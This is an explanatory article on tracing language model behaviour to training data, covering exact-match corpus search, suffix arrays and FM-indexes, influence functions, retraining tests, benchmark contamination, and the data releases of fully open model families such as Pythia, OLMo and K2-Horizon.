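# Tracing language model behaviour to training data: corpus search, embeddings and influence functions on fully open models

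## What it means to trace an answer to training data

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, the corpus, adjusting it until its predictions fit that text rather than writing in its knowledge by hand. If the trained model reliably answers a question, it learned to do so from something in the corpus, and anyone who can read the corpus can search for the source. Most developers do not release their corpus, but a few groups do. Researchers call a model fully open when its developers release its weights (the learned numbers inside it), its complete training data, its training code and usually some copies of the model saved during training.

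Training data attribution is the search for the training texts behind a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work, divides the methods into those that look for matching strings of text and those that calculate from the model itself how much each training text mattered. People use these methods to check whether test questions appeared in a model's training data and to find out where an ability came from. In both cases, "behind" can mean several things, which an example helps to distinguish.

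### One question and four texts

Take the test question "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" and a model that correctly answers "Leonardo da Vinci". Suppose the corpus contains these texts:

- a quiz page with exactly this question and its answer;
- another quiz page, with the line "Name the artist behind the portrait known as La Gioconda" and the same answer;
- a magazine article about Florence whose author mentions in passing that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa;
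- a chemistry worksheet with twenty short questions, each followed by a single name and nothing else.

The La Gioconda pairing comes from Leech's *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, a funding proposal on the website Manifund. It illustrates a semantic duplicate, a training text worded differently from a test item, where learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. Leech calls the pair "more than just a rephrasing", presumably because connecting the two questions requires knowing that both names refer to the same painting.

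The worksheet has nothing to do with painting, but training on thousands of such sheets gives a model many examples of a short question followed by a short name. If an automatic grader accepts only "Leonardo da Vinci", a model that hasn't picked up this pattern could have learned the painter's name and still be marked wrong for replying with three paragraphs.

### How a text changes a model

Before training, software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its predictions. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so worse predictions have a higher loss. If the model gives "Leonardo" a probability of 0.2 after the Mona Lisa question,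 the loss on that token is about 1.61. At 0.8 it is about 0.22, and at 1 it is zero.

Training lowers the loss by means of the gradient. This is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step the other way. In its simplest form, one step on a training text $z$ is

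$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(z, \theta_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Real training runs process many texts per step and use fancier steps, but the idea is the same.

A language model uses the same parameters for everything it does. A training step on a chemistry worksheet therefore also slightly raises or lowers the probability that the model answers "Leonardo" when asked who painted the Mona Lisa. The finished parameters are the result of all these steps, with no record of which text contributed what, so tracing an answer is hard even with the whole corpus on disk.

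Training also happens in stages. Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a typical case. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn largely from web pages and other existing documents. Mid-training follows, on 100 billion tokens that the team selected to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, deliberately including instructions and worked reasoning. The models then train on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on their size, to learn to handle long documents.

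Post-training then turns the text predictor into a model that answers requests. It usually begins with supervised examples, which are prompts paired with good answers. Preference data come next. Each example has two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and training makes the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the model learns partly from its own answers in this stage, a published file of prompts does not contain everything it learned from.

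A test question can enter the training data at any stage. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including benchmark files on public websites, blog posts that walk through a solution, instruction collections that resemble test questions, and developers who add the questions deliberately to climb a leaderboard. The stages differ greatly in size. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data and 1.6 billion of post-training data for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an earlier model from the same institute. A search of only the pretraining data would cover more than 99% of the text but could still miss a test question, because the post-training data is the part most likely to resemble one.

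### Presence, resemblance, influence, effect

A training text can stand in four relations to a test item, and each one takes different evidence to establish.

| Relation | The claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The text is in the corpus | The complete corpus and a way to search it for exact strings |
| Resemblance | The text is close to the test item in wording or meaning | A measure of similarity, plus a judgement on whether "close" means "equivalent" |
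| Estimated influence | A formula gives the text a high score for its contribution to the answer | The text, the model's parameters and a case for trusting the formula |
| Actual effect | The model would do differently on the item without the text | Models trained with and without the text |

Presence is the easiest to settle, because an exact search will find the quiz page if it is in the corpus. It is much less clear what a match shows about the model. Liu and colleagues built a tool that matches a model's output against its training data, and they warn users not to assume that the retrieved documents had a causal effect on the output. Barez and colleagues go further and describe this kind of search as showing whether the model relied on rote memory, but a match alone can't establish that. The model could have memorised the quiz page, but so many other documents name the painter of the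 Mona Lisa that it would very likely have known the answer anyway. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence too. The La Gioconda question shares only the word "the" with the test question, so an exact search for the test question would miss it.

To catch that kind of case, researchers use embeddings to compare texts by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. Researchers often compare two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) use these scores only to shortlist pairs, then have a language model judge them, because a high score does not guarantee a duplicate. The Florence article, for example,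 might well score higher against the test question than the La Gioconda quiz does.

Presence and resemblance also share a more basic limitation, because anyone can establish both without running the model. If a large model that names Leonardo and a tiny one that produces gibberish were trained on the same corpus, every match and similarity score would be the same for both. These measures therefore can't explain why the two models answer differently.

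Influence functions take the model into account. They estimate, without retraining, how the loss on a chosen question or output (the query) would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) motivate them by asking how the model's behaviour would change if a given sequence were added to its training data. They also acknowledge that, for neural networks, influence functions have predicted this change poorly. The calculation concerns small changes around the final parameters, whereas removing a text halfway through training can alter everything the model learns afterwards. A high influence score is therefore best read as a prediction of what retraining would show, and it still needs to be checked.

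The text with the highest score may not be the one a human would pick. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes texts that contain a fact from texts that move the model towards predicting it. The paper uses "attribution" only for finding texts that contain the fact, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Given this distinction, it is not odd for a chemistry worksheet to outscore an article on Florence.

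That leaves the actual effect. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) takes as the natural ground truth the change in loss after removing some texts and retraining by the same procedure. With $q$ for the test question and its correct answer, and $S$ for the removed texts, this is

$$\Delta(S) = L(q, \theta_{\text{without } S}) - L(q, \theta_{\text{full}}).$$

A positive value means the model does worse on the question when trained without the texts in $S$. When $S$ is a single training example, this is the leave-one-out effect.

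Measuring it is very expensive. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which they price at $2.75 million. Retraining without one quiz page would cost that much again, and the OLMo 2 corpus has over three billion documents. One extra run may not be enough, because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the texts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this randomness makes retraining results a noisy standard of comparison. The effect of one page has to be distinguishable from the difference between two runs on identical data.

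Redundancy makes the result harder to interpret, even with an unlimited budget. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that leaving out one example among millions or billions will generally not change a model's overall behaviour much. Suppose the corpus holds ten copies of the quiz page and nothing else about the painting. Removing any one copy probably leaves the answer intact, so all ten leave-one-out effects are close to zero, yet removing all ten could eliminate the answer. An "actual effect" is always the effect of removing a particular set of texts, so a null result for one page is weak evidence about the influence of the fact printed on it.

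In practice, researchers use retraining tests that need less compute, with small models or a short extra round of training on the texts in question. These experiments can establish a real effect, but only in the setting tested. Applying the result to a full-scale training run requires a further assumption.

### Why it matters whether the model has met the question

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for scoring models. People use the score to estimate how well a model would do on similar questions it hasn't seen. Suppose a model can answer 60% of unseen questions, but 200 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It scores 68%, and nobody can tell from the score alone that eight of those points came from memory. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both get 92% on an exam,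 one by working through the questions and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand.

Contamination is the presence in the training data of test items or their equivalents. Developers try to remove suspected copies before training, a step called decontamination, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of a question can remain after the original is removed. Keeping the test secret does not fully solve this, because two people can independently write the same question about, for example, the Mona Lisa. Leech expects that, for short tasks, even private test questions by now match something in the training data.

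By this definition, the quiz page is contamination, and so is the La Gioconda question, provided that learning one is enough to answer the other. The Florence article is harder to classify. Angulo and colleagues hold that prior access is contamination only when it lets the model score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure, which seems right. Reading about Florence is a legitimate way to acquire general knowledge, if that is what the benchmark tests. But if it tests whether a model can identify painters from descriptions of their brushwork, a model that remembers the article can answer without that ability.

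In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) prefer to define contamination by its outcome, as an inflated score that does not generalise, whatever the cause. They argue that an internet-scale corpus probably contains samples of almost any task, which leaves no clear line between contaminated and clean. This definition is sensible for models with undisclosed training data, since outsiders can measure only the outcome. With an open corpus, it blurs a useful distinction, because researchers can examine separately whether test data is present and whether it affects the score. The effect still matters, since, as *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) puts it, contamination that has no impact on performance arguably doesn't matter much for interpreting a score.

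### Where an ability came from

The same paper also points out that any trained model that beats random guessing must have got its ability from somewhere in its corpus, and that the source is not always contamination. Finding that source is worthwhile even when no benchmark is involved. Grosse and colleagues want to know whether a model that solves a mathematics problem is piecing together passages from its training data or combining what it has learned in new ways, and they expect the answer to affect forecasts of AI progress. Leech raises a similar concern that if test scores are rising because larger corpora contain more near-copies of the tests, we should expect less progress on tasks that are truly new, such as research.

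The same tools serve both purposes, but the useful hits differ. Someone checking for contamination would discard the chemistry worksheet, while someone who wants to know how the model learned to reply with a bare name would want that worksheet and the thousands like it. This second kind of inquiry also makes it harder to rely on what *LMD3* (2024) calls the "data attribution hypothesis", the assumption that a behaviour goes back to a specific set of training examples that is small relative to the corpus. The assumption is very plausible for an obscure fact that only three documents mention. There may be no such small set for the habit of answering briefly, but a program that lists the ten highest-scoring texts will still list ten.

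## Which models release enough to be checked

Each way of tracing an answer requires different files. Corpus search requires the text from every training stage, and influence functions also require the model's weights to calculate gradients. To see when a model learned something, researchers need checkpoints, the copies saved during training, and a record of the order of the training data. Retraining also requires the original code and settings. A fully open model allows most or all of these checks.

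Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, but the developer keeps the training data private. With the weights of Llama 2, a researcher can calculate how a training step on the La Gioconda quiz page would change the answer to the Mona Lisa question, or train the model further on that page and measure the result. But the researcher can't find out whether Llama 2 was already trained on the page.

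Some developers describe their data without releasing it, which is of limited help. Meta published the mixture of sources behind its first LLaMA model but not the code that processed them. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) reports that models trained on an open reconstruction of the mixture did not fully match LLaMA's benchmark results.

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 criteria on average, and the 14 with substantial access to data and code met 16.1. Part of that gap arises because access to data and code counted both in grouping the releases and in scoring them. No release in either group met the criterion on reporting overlap between training data and test questions. Some developers had measured this overlap for selected benchmarks,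 but that was not enough to meet the criterion. Outsiders who want a full measurement have to search the training data themselves, which they can do only if the corpus is open.

### Pythia

The research group EleutherAI built Pythia for experiments rather than everyday use. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. They trained all eight sizes again on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicate documents. They trained every model on about 300 billion tokens. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion, so training the second set of models took about one and a half passes through it.

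The Pythia models were trained on their data in the same order, with about 2.1 million tokens per step. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each model, one before training, ten at early steps and the rest every 1,000 steps. They also released a script that rebuilds the exact contents of any step. Suppose a Pythia model can name the painter of the Mona Lisa at step 40,000 but couldn't at step 39,000. The text that triggered the change is among the 2.1 billion tokens between those checkpoints, although earlier texts may have contributed most to what the model learned. Because the order is shared, a researcher can also check how the same text affected a smaller or larger model.

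The script matters for simple searches too. The Pile contains 334 billion tokens, and the standard Pythia models were not trained on about a tenth of it, so finding a text there does not prove that they were trained on it. Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to count from the rebuilt training data instead. EleutherAI also distributes the Pile in its shuffled form, which *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses to train small new models.

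Checkpoints also greatly reduce the compute needed for retraining tests. Biderman and colleagues reran only the last 7% or 21% of training, after changing most of the pronouns in that text to feminine ones. The resulting models scored lower on a benchmark for gender bias. This method measures an actual effect of training data, but only for text used late in training. Hubble, a later suite of open models, includes some models trained with chosen texts inserted into their data and others trained without them.

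Pythia's main weakness is its age. According to *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum of a technical report about a newer suite, even the 12-billion-parameter Pythia does no better than chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It also solves fewer than 5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, so it is poorly suited to studying where mathematical reasoning comes from.

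### LLM360: from Amber to K2-Horizon

LLM360 is a project based at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. In *Crystal* (2024), the team promises to release the datasets, data preparation scripts, training code and many checkpoints for every model. The project's first two models were Amber, for English text, and CrystalCoder, for English and code, each with 6.7 billion parameters.

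For Amber, Liu and colleagues shuffled a corpus of 1.26 trillion tokens, split it into 360 equal chunks of about 3.5 billion tokens, and released a checkpoint for each chunk. CrystalCoder was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens and has 143 checkpoints. The team also released both models' optimizer states, which contain the running averages of earlier gradients that the optimizer uses to compute each training step. Restarting without these averages disturbs the training, so a researcher needs them to restart Amber partway through, swap one chunk for another, and otherwise continue much as the original run did.

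Pythia also has optimizer states, so Amber's main additions were four times as much text and a fuller record of the training run. Liu and colleagues tested all 360 checkpoints on four benchmarks and published the scores. Amber's MMLU score, for example, fell and then rose, and anyone can inspect the chunks of training data used around the turning point.

The project's later models are much larger. *LLM360 K2* (2025) presents a 65-billion-parameter model as the first fully open one of that size. Its successor, described in *K2-V2* (2025), has 70 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 12 trillion tokens. The release also includes the mid-training data and supervised examples. The developers removed duplicates from the web text before deciding which documents to repeat, so that any repetition would be deliberate. This helps anyone studying how the number of copies affects memorisation.

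In September 2026 the same team released K2-Horizon, six models from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters, about 23 billion, for each token. Four of the six share one pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and these four include two pairs that were trained on identical batches. As with Pythia, researchers can hold the data fixed and vary the model, but these models are far more capable.

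The K2-Horizon team released the complete data only for pretraining, although Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* treats the whole release as complete. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 21.6 terabytes of data, all in five pretraining collections. For the later stages, which include about 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training data and 330 billion tokens of supervised examples for the largest model, the team released the programs that produced the data so that others can regenerate it. Language models wrote much of this text, and running the programs again would probably produce different wording, so nobody can run a reliable exact search over everything K2-Horizon was trained on.

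### The OLMo line

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has the longest series of fully open releases that include post-training data. The series began in 2024 with the first OLMo model and its corpus, which *Dolma* (2024) puts at three trillion tokens. The next generation has models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists their full training data and thousands of checkpoints among the released files. OLMoTrace searches the largest model's training data, which contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

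Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has separately named data for each training stage. Pretraining uses Dolma 3 Mix, mid-training uses Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, the long-document stage uses Dolma 3 Longmino Mix, and post-training uses a group of datasets called Dolci.

For the first three stages, Ettinger and colleagues released both the mix (the tokens the models trained on) and the larger pool of text they drew it from. The pretraining pool has 9 trillion tokens. The mix is the better place to search for a test question, because the pool can include pages that no model trained on. The mix also repeats some documents, so counting copies in the pool doesn't show how many were in the training data.

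Post-training produces several versions of Olmo 3, each with its own data. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. For another version, RL-Zero, Ettinger and colleagues skipped the supervised examples and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They were responding to other researchers' finding that reinforcement learning could raise a model's benchmark scores even when the rewards had nothing to do with whether its answers were right. One explanation is that the test questions appeared in earlier training data and reinforcement learning merely brings out answers the model had already learned. Nobody can rule this out for a model whose pretraining data is secret. For RL-Zero, they removed overlaps between the reinforcement learning prompts and the earlier data, and others can check how well they did it.

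Two smaller releases followed in 2026. In March, Ai2 (2026) announced Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture that matched Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer tokens. Olmicro followed on 30 November, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes it as five base models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. It looks like a very good modern replacement for Pythia because it uses one recipe for all sizes and includes 1,707 checkpoints, optimizer states, training data and logs. According to *Olmicro*, the release leaves out post-trained models and the code for making them, although the technical report includes results from post-training experiments. Olmo 3 is still the better choice for studying post-training.

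The blog post *Open and Shut* points out that Ai2 used Qwen to write some of the mathematics data for Olmo and took some worked reasoning from GPT-4, and questions whether a corpus with text from closed-data models still counts as open. Text of unknown origin can still be searched, since it is in the corpus like any other text.

Finding where an ability came from is harder. If Qwen had trained on a benchmark and then written a near-copy of one of the benchmark's questions, a search of Olmo's corpus could find the near-copy but couldn't trace it back to Qwen's training data. The problem is growing, since about 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic.

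### Other families

Apertus, a Swiss family of models, has a complete release for text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) publicly lists every training dataset, with versions and licences, and adds the supervised examples and preference pairs. The checkpoints from the post-training stages are available behind an access gate. Marin, a Stanford project with base models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, also qualifies. Islam and Zaman gave both models credit for replicable data and training code.

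*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, among earlier fully open releases. Instella-MoE itself has 16 billion parameters and comes with training code, data mixtures and checkpoints from every major stage. If a source in a mixture changes or disappears, though, nobody can rebuild the corpus exactly. Comma, a 7-billion-parameter base model, was trained on the Common Pile, a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text that others may legally redistribute.

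The table compares the main families, with Llama 2 as an open-weight example.

| Release | Parameters | Training text available | Checkpoints | How complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70M–12B | All, in training order (300B tokens read) | 154 per model | Complete |
| Amber (2023) | 6.7B | All pretraining text, in 360 chunks (1.26T tokens) | 360 | Complete |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 7B–32B | All stages (4.6T tokens for 32B Instruct) | Thousands | Complete |
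| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7B and 32B | All stages (about 6T tokens) | All intermediate ones | Complete |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 70B | All stages (about 12T tokens in pretraining) | Yes | Complete |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | 0.9B–375B | Pretraining only (up to 22T tokens) | 380 in total | Partial after pretraining |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | 8B | All stages | Post-training stages, gated | Complete for text |
| Olmicro (2026) | 275M–2.7B | All | 1,707 in total | Complete, base models only |
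| Llama 2 (2023) | 7B–70B | None | Final weights | Open-weight |

### What carries over to closed models

Most people who worry about contaminated benchmarks are thinking of closed models, whose developers release neither weights nor data. Fully open models are generally smaller than the leading closed ones and train on less text, though outsiders can't tell by how much. Even compared with a model of the same size, a fully open model can train on far less text. Ettinger and colleagues say Olmo 3 Think 32B trained on about a sixth as many tokens as the open-weight Qwen 3 32B.

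K2-Horizon narrows the gap with proprietary models. Its developers report that the largest version beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on a test of tool use, while expert-level science remains its main weakness. But K2-Horizon is so new that most existing results come from other models. For instance, the contamination study by Spiesberger and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.

Findings about texts and search methods should carry over best to other models. A string-matching filter that misses the La Gioconda question will miss it whichever model is trained on the data. A test question that appears on many public web pages is probably in closed developers' data too, unless their filters caught it. Findings about the effects of training are less certain to carry over, but they are more credible when the effects appear in unrelated models. Spiesberger and colleagues saw similar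 gains from semantic duplicates in Olmo 3 and two generations of Qwen. They didn't need to know Qwen's original data because they compared training runs from the same starting point.

Results from one small model are much riskier to extend. In Pythia, Biderman and colleagues found a link between how often relevant terms occur in the training data and how accurately a model does a task. The link appeared only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, and was largely absent from models below 2.8 billion parameters. A researcher with only the one-billion-parameter model could easily have concluded that term frequency doesn't matter. The four K2-Horizon models that share a corpus have nearly identical loss curves after rescaling, which is encouraging, but average loss can change smoothly even when particular abilities change suddenly.

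Exact figures from open models don't carry over to GPT or Claude. The share of a benchmark with duplicates in Olmo's corpus depends on what Ai2 collected and removed, as do the number of points by which contamination raises a score and any list of the most influential texts.

Faults found in open corpora are also not evidence that closed ones are cleaner. Spiesberger and colleagues found questions from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, and the Olmo team has since fixed the error. Outsiders could catch it because Ai2 had published the data, but they couldn't check a closed developer's data for the same mistake.

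## Finding exact copies in trillions of words

Search tools build an index of the corpus beforehand so that they don't have to read all of it each time they look for a test question. The training data of OLMo 2 32B has 4.6 trillion tokens. At two bytes per token, reading it from start to finish would take over two hours on a disk that reads 1.2 gigabytes per second.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, did this for ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes of text. They used Elasticsearch, a search engine whose index lists the documents that contain each word. They then searched four of the corpora for the test sets of 82 datasets, and counted a test item as contaminated if a single document contained all of its input fields, such as both sentences of a pair the model has to compare. They found no contaminated items from 67 of the 82 datasets. RedPajama,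 an open imitation of LLaMA's training data, was the most contaminated corpus and contained every test item of COPA, a benchmark about cause and effect.

An index of words is poorly suited to finding long exact phrases because the lists for common words are enormous and grow with the corpus. Later tools sort the text itself instead.

### Sorting every ending

Take the word "banana" and add the marker # to show where it ends. A suffix is everything from some position to the end, so there are seven suffixes. In alphabetical order, with # before every letter, they are:

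| Suffix | Starting position | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|
| # | 7 | a |
| a# | 6 | n |
| ana# | 4 | n |
| anana# | 2 | b |
| banana# | 1 | none |
| na# | 5 | a |
| nana# | 3 | a |

The list of starting positions (7, 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3) is the suffix array. It doesn't need to contain the suffixes, since a program can look up the letters in the original text.

Each occurrence of a phrase is the beginning of a suffix, and sorting puts all suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. A program can then find "ana" by binary search. It compares "ana" with the suffix in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. One search finds the first suffix that begins with "ana" and another finds the last. These are in the third and fourth rows, so the phrase occurs twice, at positions 4 and 2. Doubling the length of the text adds one step to each search, so each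 search of a trillion tokens takes only about 40 steps.

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four open corpora totalling five trillion tokens, sorting by token rather than by letter. Each token takes two bytes, and its entry in the array takes another five. The index stays on disk, and counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, even if the phrase is 1,000 tokens long. The older approach stored a table of all phrases up to some fixed length. For RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token phrases alone would need 28 terabytes, while the suffix array needs about 10 and handles phrases of any length. Each match gives a position in the text, so the engine can also retrieve the document around it.

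Using more disk space can make lookups faster. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) keep a thinned-out copy of the sorted list in memory, so each lookup needs only one disk read. They report exact lookups about 33 times faster than infini-gram's, using a 21.6-terabyte index for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

Searching for long phrases matters because short ones are common. Liu and colleagues took documents that the Pile's creators had held out for testing and removed close copies of them from the training text. For over 90% of the tokens in these documents, the preceding four-token sequence still appeared somewhere in the training text, so a match of four or five tokens is not a sign of contamination.

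To remove the close copies, they discarded every training document that had at least 80% of its 13-grams in the test data. This removed 0.6% of the Pile's documents. Because the filter measures how much of a document overlaps with the test data, it would keep a long blog post that quotes one test question in full. To find out whether a question is in the corpus, it is better to measure how much of the question appears there.

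### A smaller index that is slower to read

Doing that for raw web crawls requires a more compact index. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the FM-index, a data structure common in genetics. It relies on the last column of the banana table, which holds the letter before each suffix.

To count "ana", a program works backwards from the final "a". Three suffixes begin with "a", and the letters before them are n, n and b, so "na" occurs twice. Copies of a letter appear in the last column in the same order as the suffixes they begin, so the first n belongs to "na#" and the second to "nana#". The letter before each of these suffixes is an "a", so "ana" also occurs twice. The FM-index doesn't store the original text, because the program can use the column to rebuild any passage backwards, one letter at a time. The index holds this column in compressed form, with only every 32nd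 entry of the suffix array.

Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine. The index takes up 0.44 times as much space as the text. The text comes from the Pile, from a filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline, and from three crawls made in early 2025 by Common Crawl, an organisation that collects web pages in bulk.

The smaller index is slower. Rebuilding a 3,000-character passage from DCLM-baseline takes about 4.5 seconds, whereas infini-gram retrieves a document in milliseconds. Counting a 50-character string in the same corpus takes about 1.7 seconds, and searching for documents that contain two different phrases is impractical. This is acceptable for checking a benchmark once, but the larger index is better when a user is waiting for results.

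### From a model's answer to matching documents

OLMoTrace uses infini-gram's index to search for pieces of a model's answer. Liu (2025) announced it in *Going beyond open data* as a feature of the Ai2 Playground, a website where people can chat with Ai2's models. Ai2 later connected it to Olmo 3, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog. OLMoTrace works in five steps.

It begins by finding every maximal matching span, a run of tokens from the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer such run. A span can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word. An answer of 458 tokens has over 100,000 possible spans, so looking up each one would be slow. Liu and colleagues found that one lookup per starting position is enough to determine the longest match. The program searches for the entire rest of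 the answer from that position. This text is almost never in the corpus, but the binary search ends where it would have been in the sorted list, and one of the two neighbouring suffixes must share the longest opening with it. For example, a search for "bad" in the banana table ends between "anana#" and "banana#". Only "banana#" starts with any of the same letters, so the longest match is "ba". After doing this for all positions in parallel, the program drops any span that lies inside another.

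Many of the remaining spans are stock phrases. The program therefore calculates each span's unigram probability by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus give $10^{-10}$. Three tokens that each have a frequency of one in 100,000 give $10^{-15}$, so the shorter span ranks as more distinctive. OLMoTrace keeps the spans with the lowest probabilities, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. When Liu and colleagues ranked spans by length instead, the documents they retrieved were less relevant.

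For each span it keeps, the program retrieves up to ten passages from the training data, chosen at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans and merges passages from the same document.

The last step is to rank the documents with BM25, which scores a document $D$ by the words it shares with a query $Q$:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{w\in Q}\text{idf}(w)\,\frac{f(w,D)\,(k+1)}{f(w,D)+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\ell}\right)}$$

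Here $f(w,D)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length and $\ell$ the average length. The weight $\text{idf}(w)$ is higher for words that occur in fewer documents. The constants $k$ and $b$, often about 1.5 and 0.75, limit how much a document gains from repeating a word and from being long. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count only about 2.2 times as much as one. Word order does not affect the score. OLMoTrace uses the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query, and ranks only the documents it has already retrieved.

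In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the spans and retrieving the passages took 4.46 seconds on average. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five 1.50. A human expert had given an earlier version 1.90 and 1.43, and GPT-4o's scores for that version were slightly lower. Only 63% of the top documents scored at least 2, which means the document is on the right topic but in a somewhat different context. The rest were too broad or about something else.

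Even a perfect relevance score would only show that a document is about the same thing as the answer, so Liu and colleagues' warning about cause and effect still applies. They also caution against treating the documents as evidence that the answer is true. They chose word-for-word matches because they assumed such texts are likely to be influential, but their evaluation doesn't test that assumption. In one of their examples, an answer says that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace shows ten documents with the same wording but doesn't indicate which of them, if any, the model learned this from. Ettinger and colleagues promised "full traceability back to training data" when they announced Olmo 3, but a tool of this kind can't deliver that. It is still useful for checking where a claim may have come from, since many of the documents come with the address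 of the original web page.

### How much of a benchmark is in a corpus

To measure contamination, Xu and colleagues cut each test item into strings of 50 characters, with a new string starting at every word. The item's contamination share is

$$\eta=\frac{\text{number of its strings that occur in the corpus}}{\text{number of its strings}}.$$

They call an item clean if the share is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more.

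"Who painted the Mona Lisa?" has only 26 characters, so this example uses a longer version: "Which Italian artist painted the portrait known as the Mona Lisa, now in the Louvre?" It has 84 characters and gives six strings. Suppose the corpus has one relevant page, which contains the exact question, a version that ends at "Mona Lisa?", or a version with "picture" instead of "portrait".

| String | Exact copy | Shortened | One word changed |
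|---|---|---|---|
| Which Italian artist painted the portrait known as | found | found | – |
| Italian artist painted the portrait known as the M | found | found | – |
| artist painted the portrait known as the Mona Lisa | found | found | – |
| painted the portrait known as the Mona Lisa, now i | found | – | – |
| the portrait known as the Mona Lisa, now in the Lo | found | – | – |
| portrait known as the Mona Lisa, now in the Louvre | found | – | – |
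| **Share** | **100%** | **50%** | **0%** |

All six strings contain "portrait", so changing that one word changes the question from dirty to clean. Capitalising the P would do the same, because the search is case-sensitive. Small edits affect longer questions less. A question with 600 characters has roughly 90 strings, and changing one word breaks only nine or ten of them. But rewording the whole question, with a change every few words, will bring the share of matching strings close to zero.

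Xu and colleagues calculated this share for 24 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 test items from each. The table lists the percentage of dirty items for some of these benchmarks. Each Common Crawl column is named after the year and week of the crawl.

| Benchmark | What it tests | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-05 | Crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
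| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| OpenbookQA | Elementary science | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
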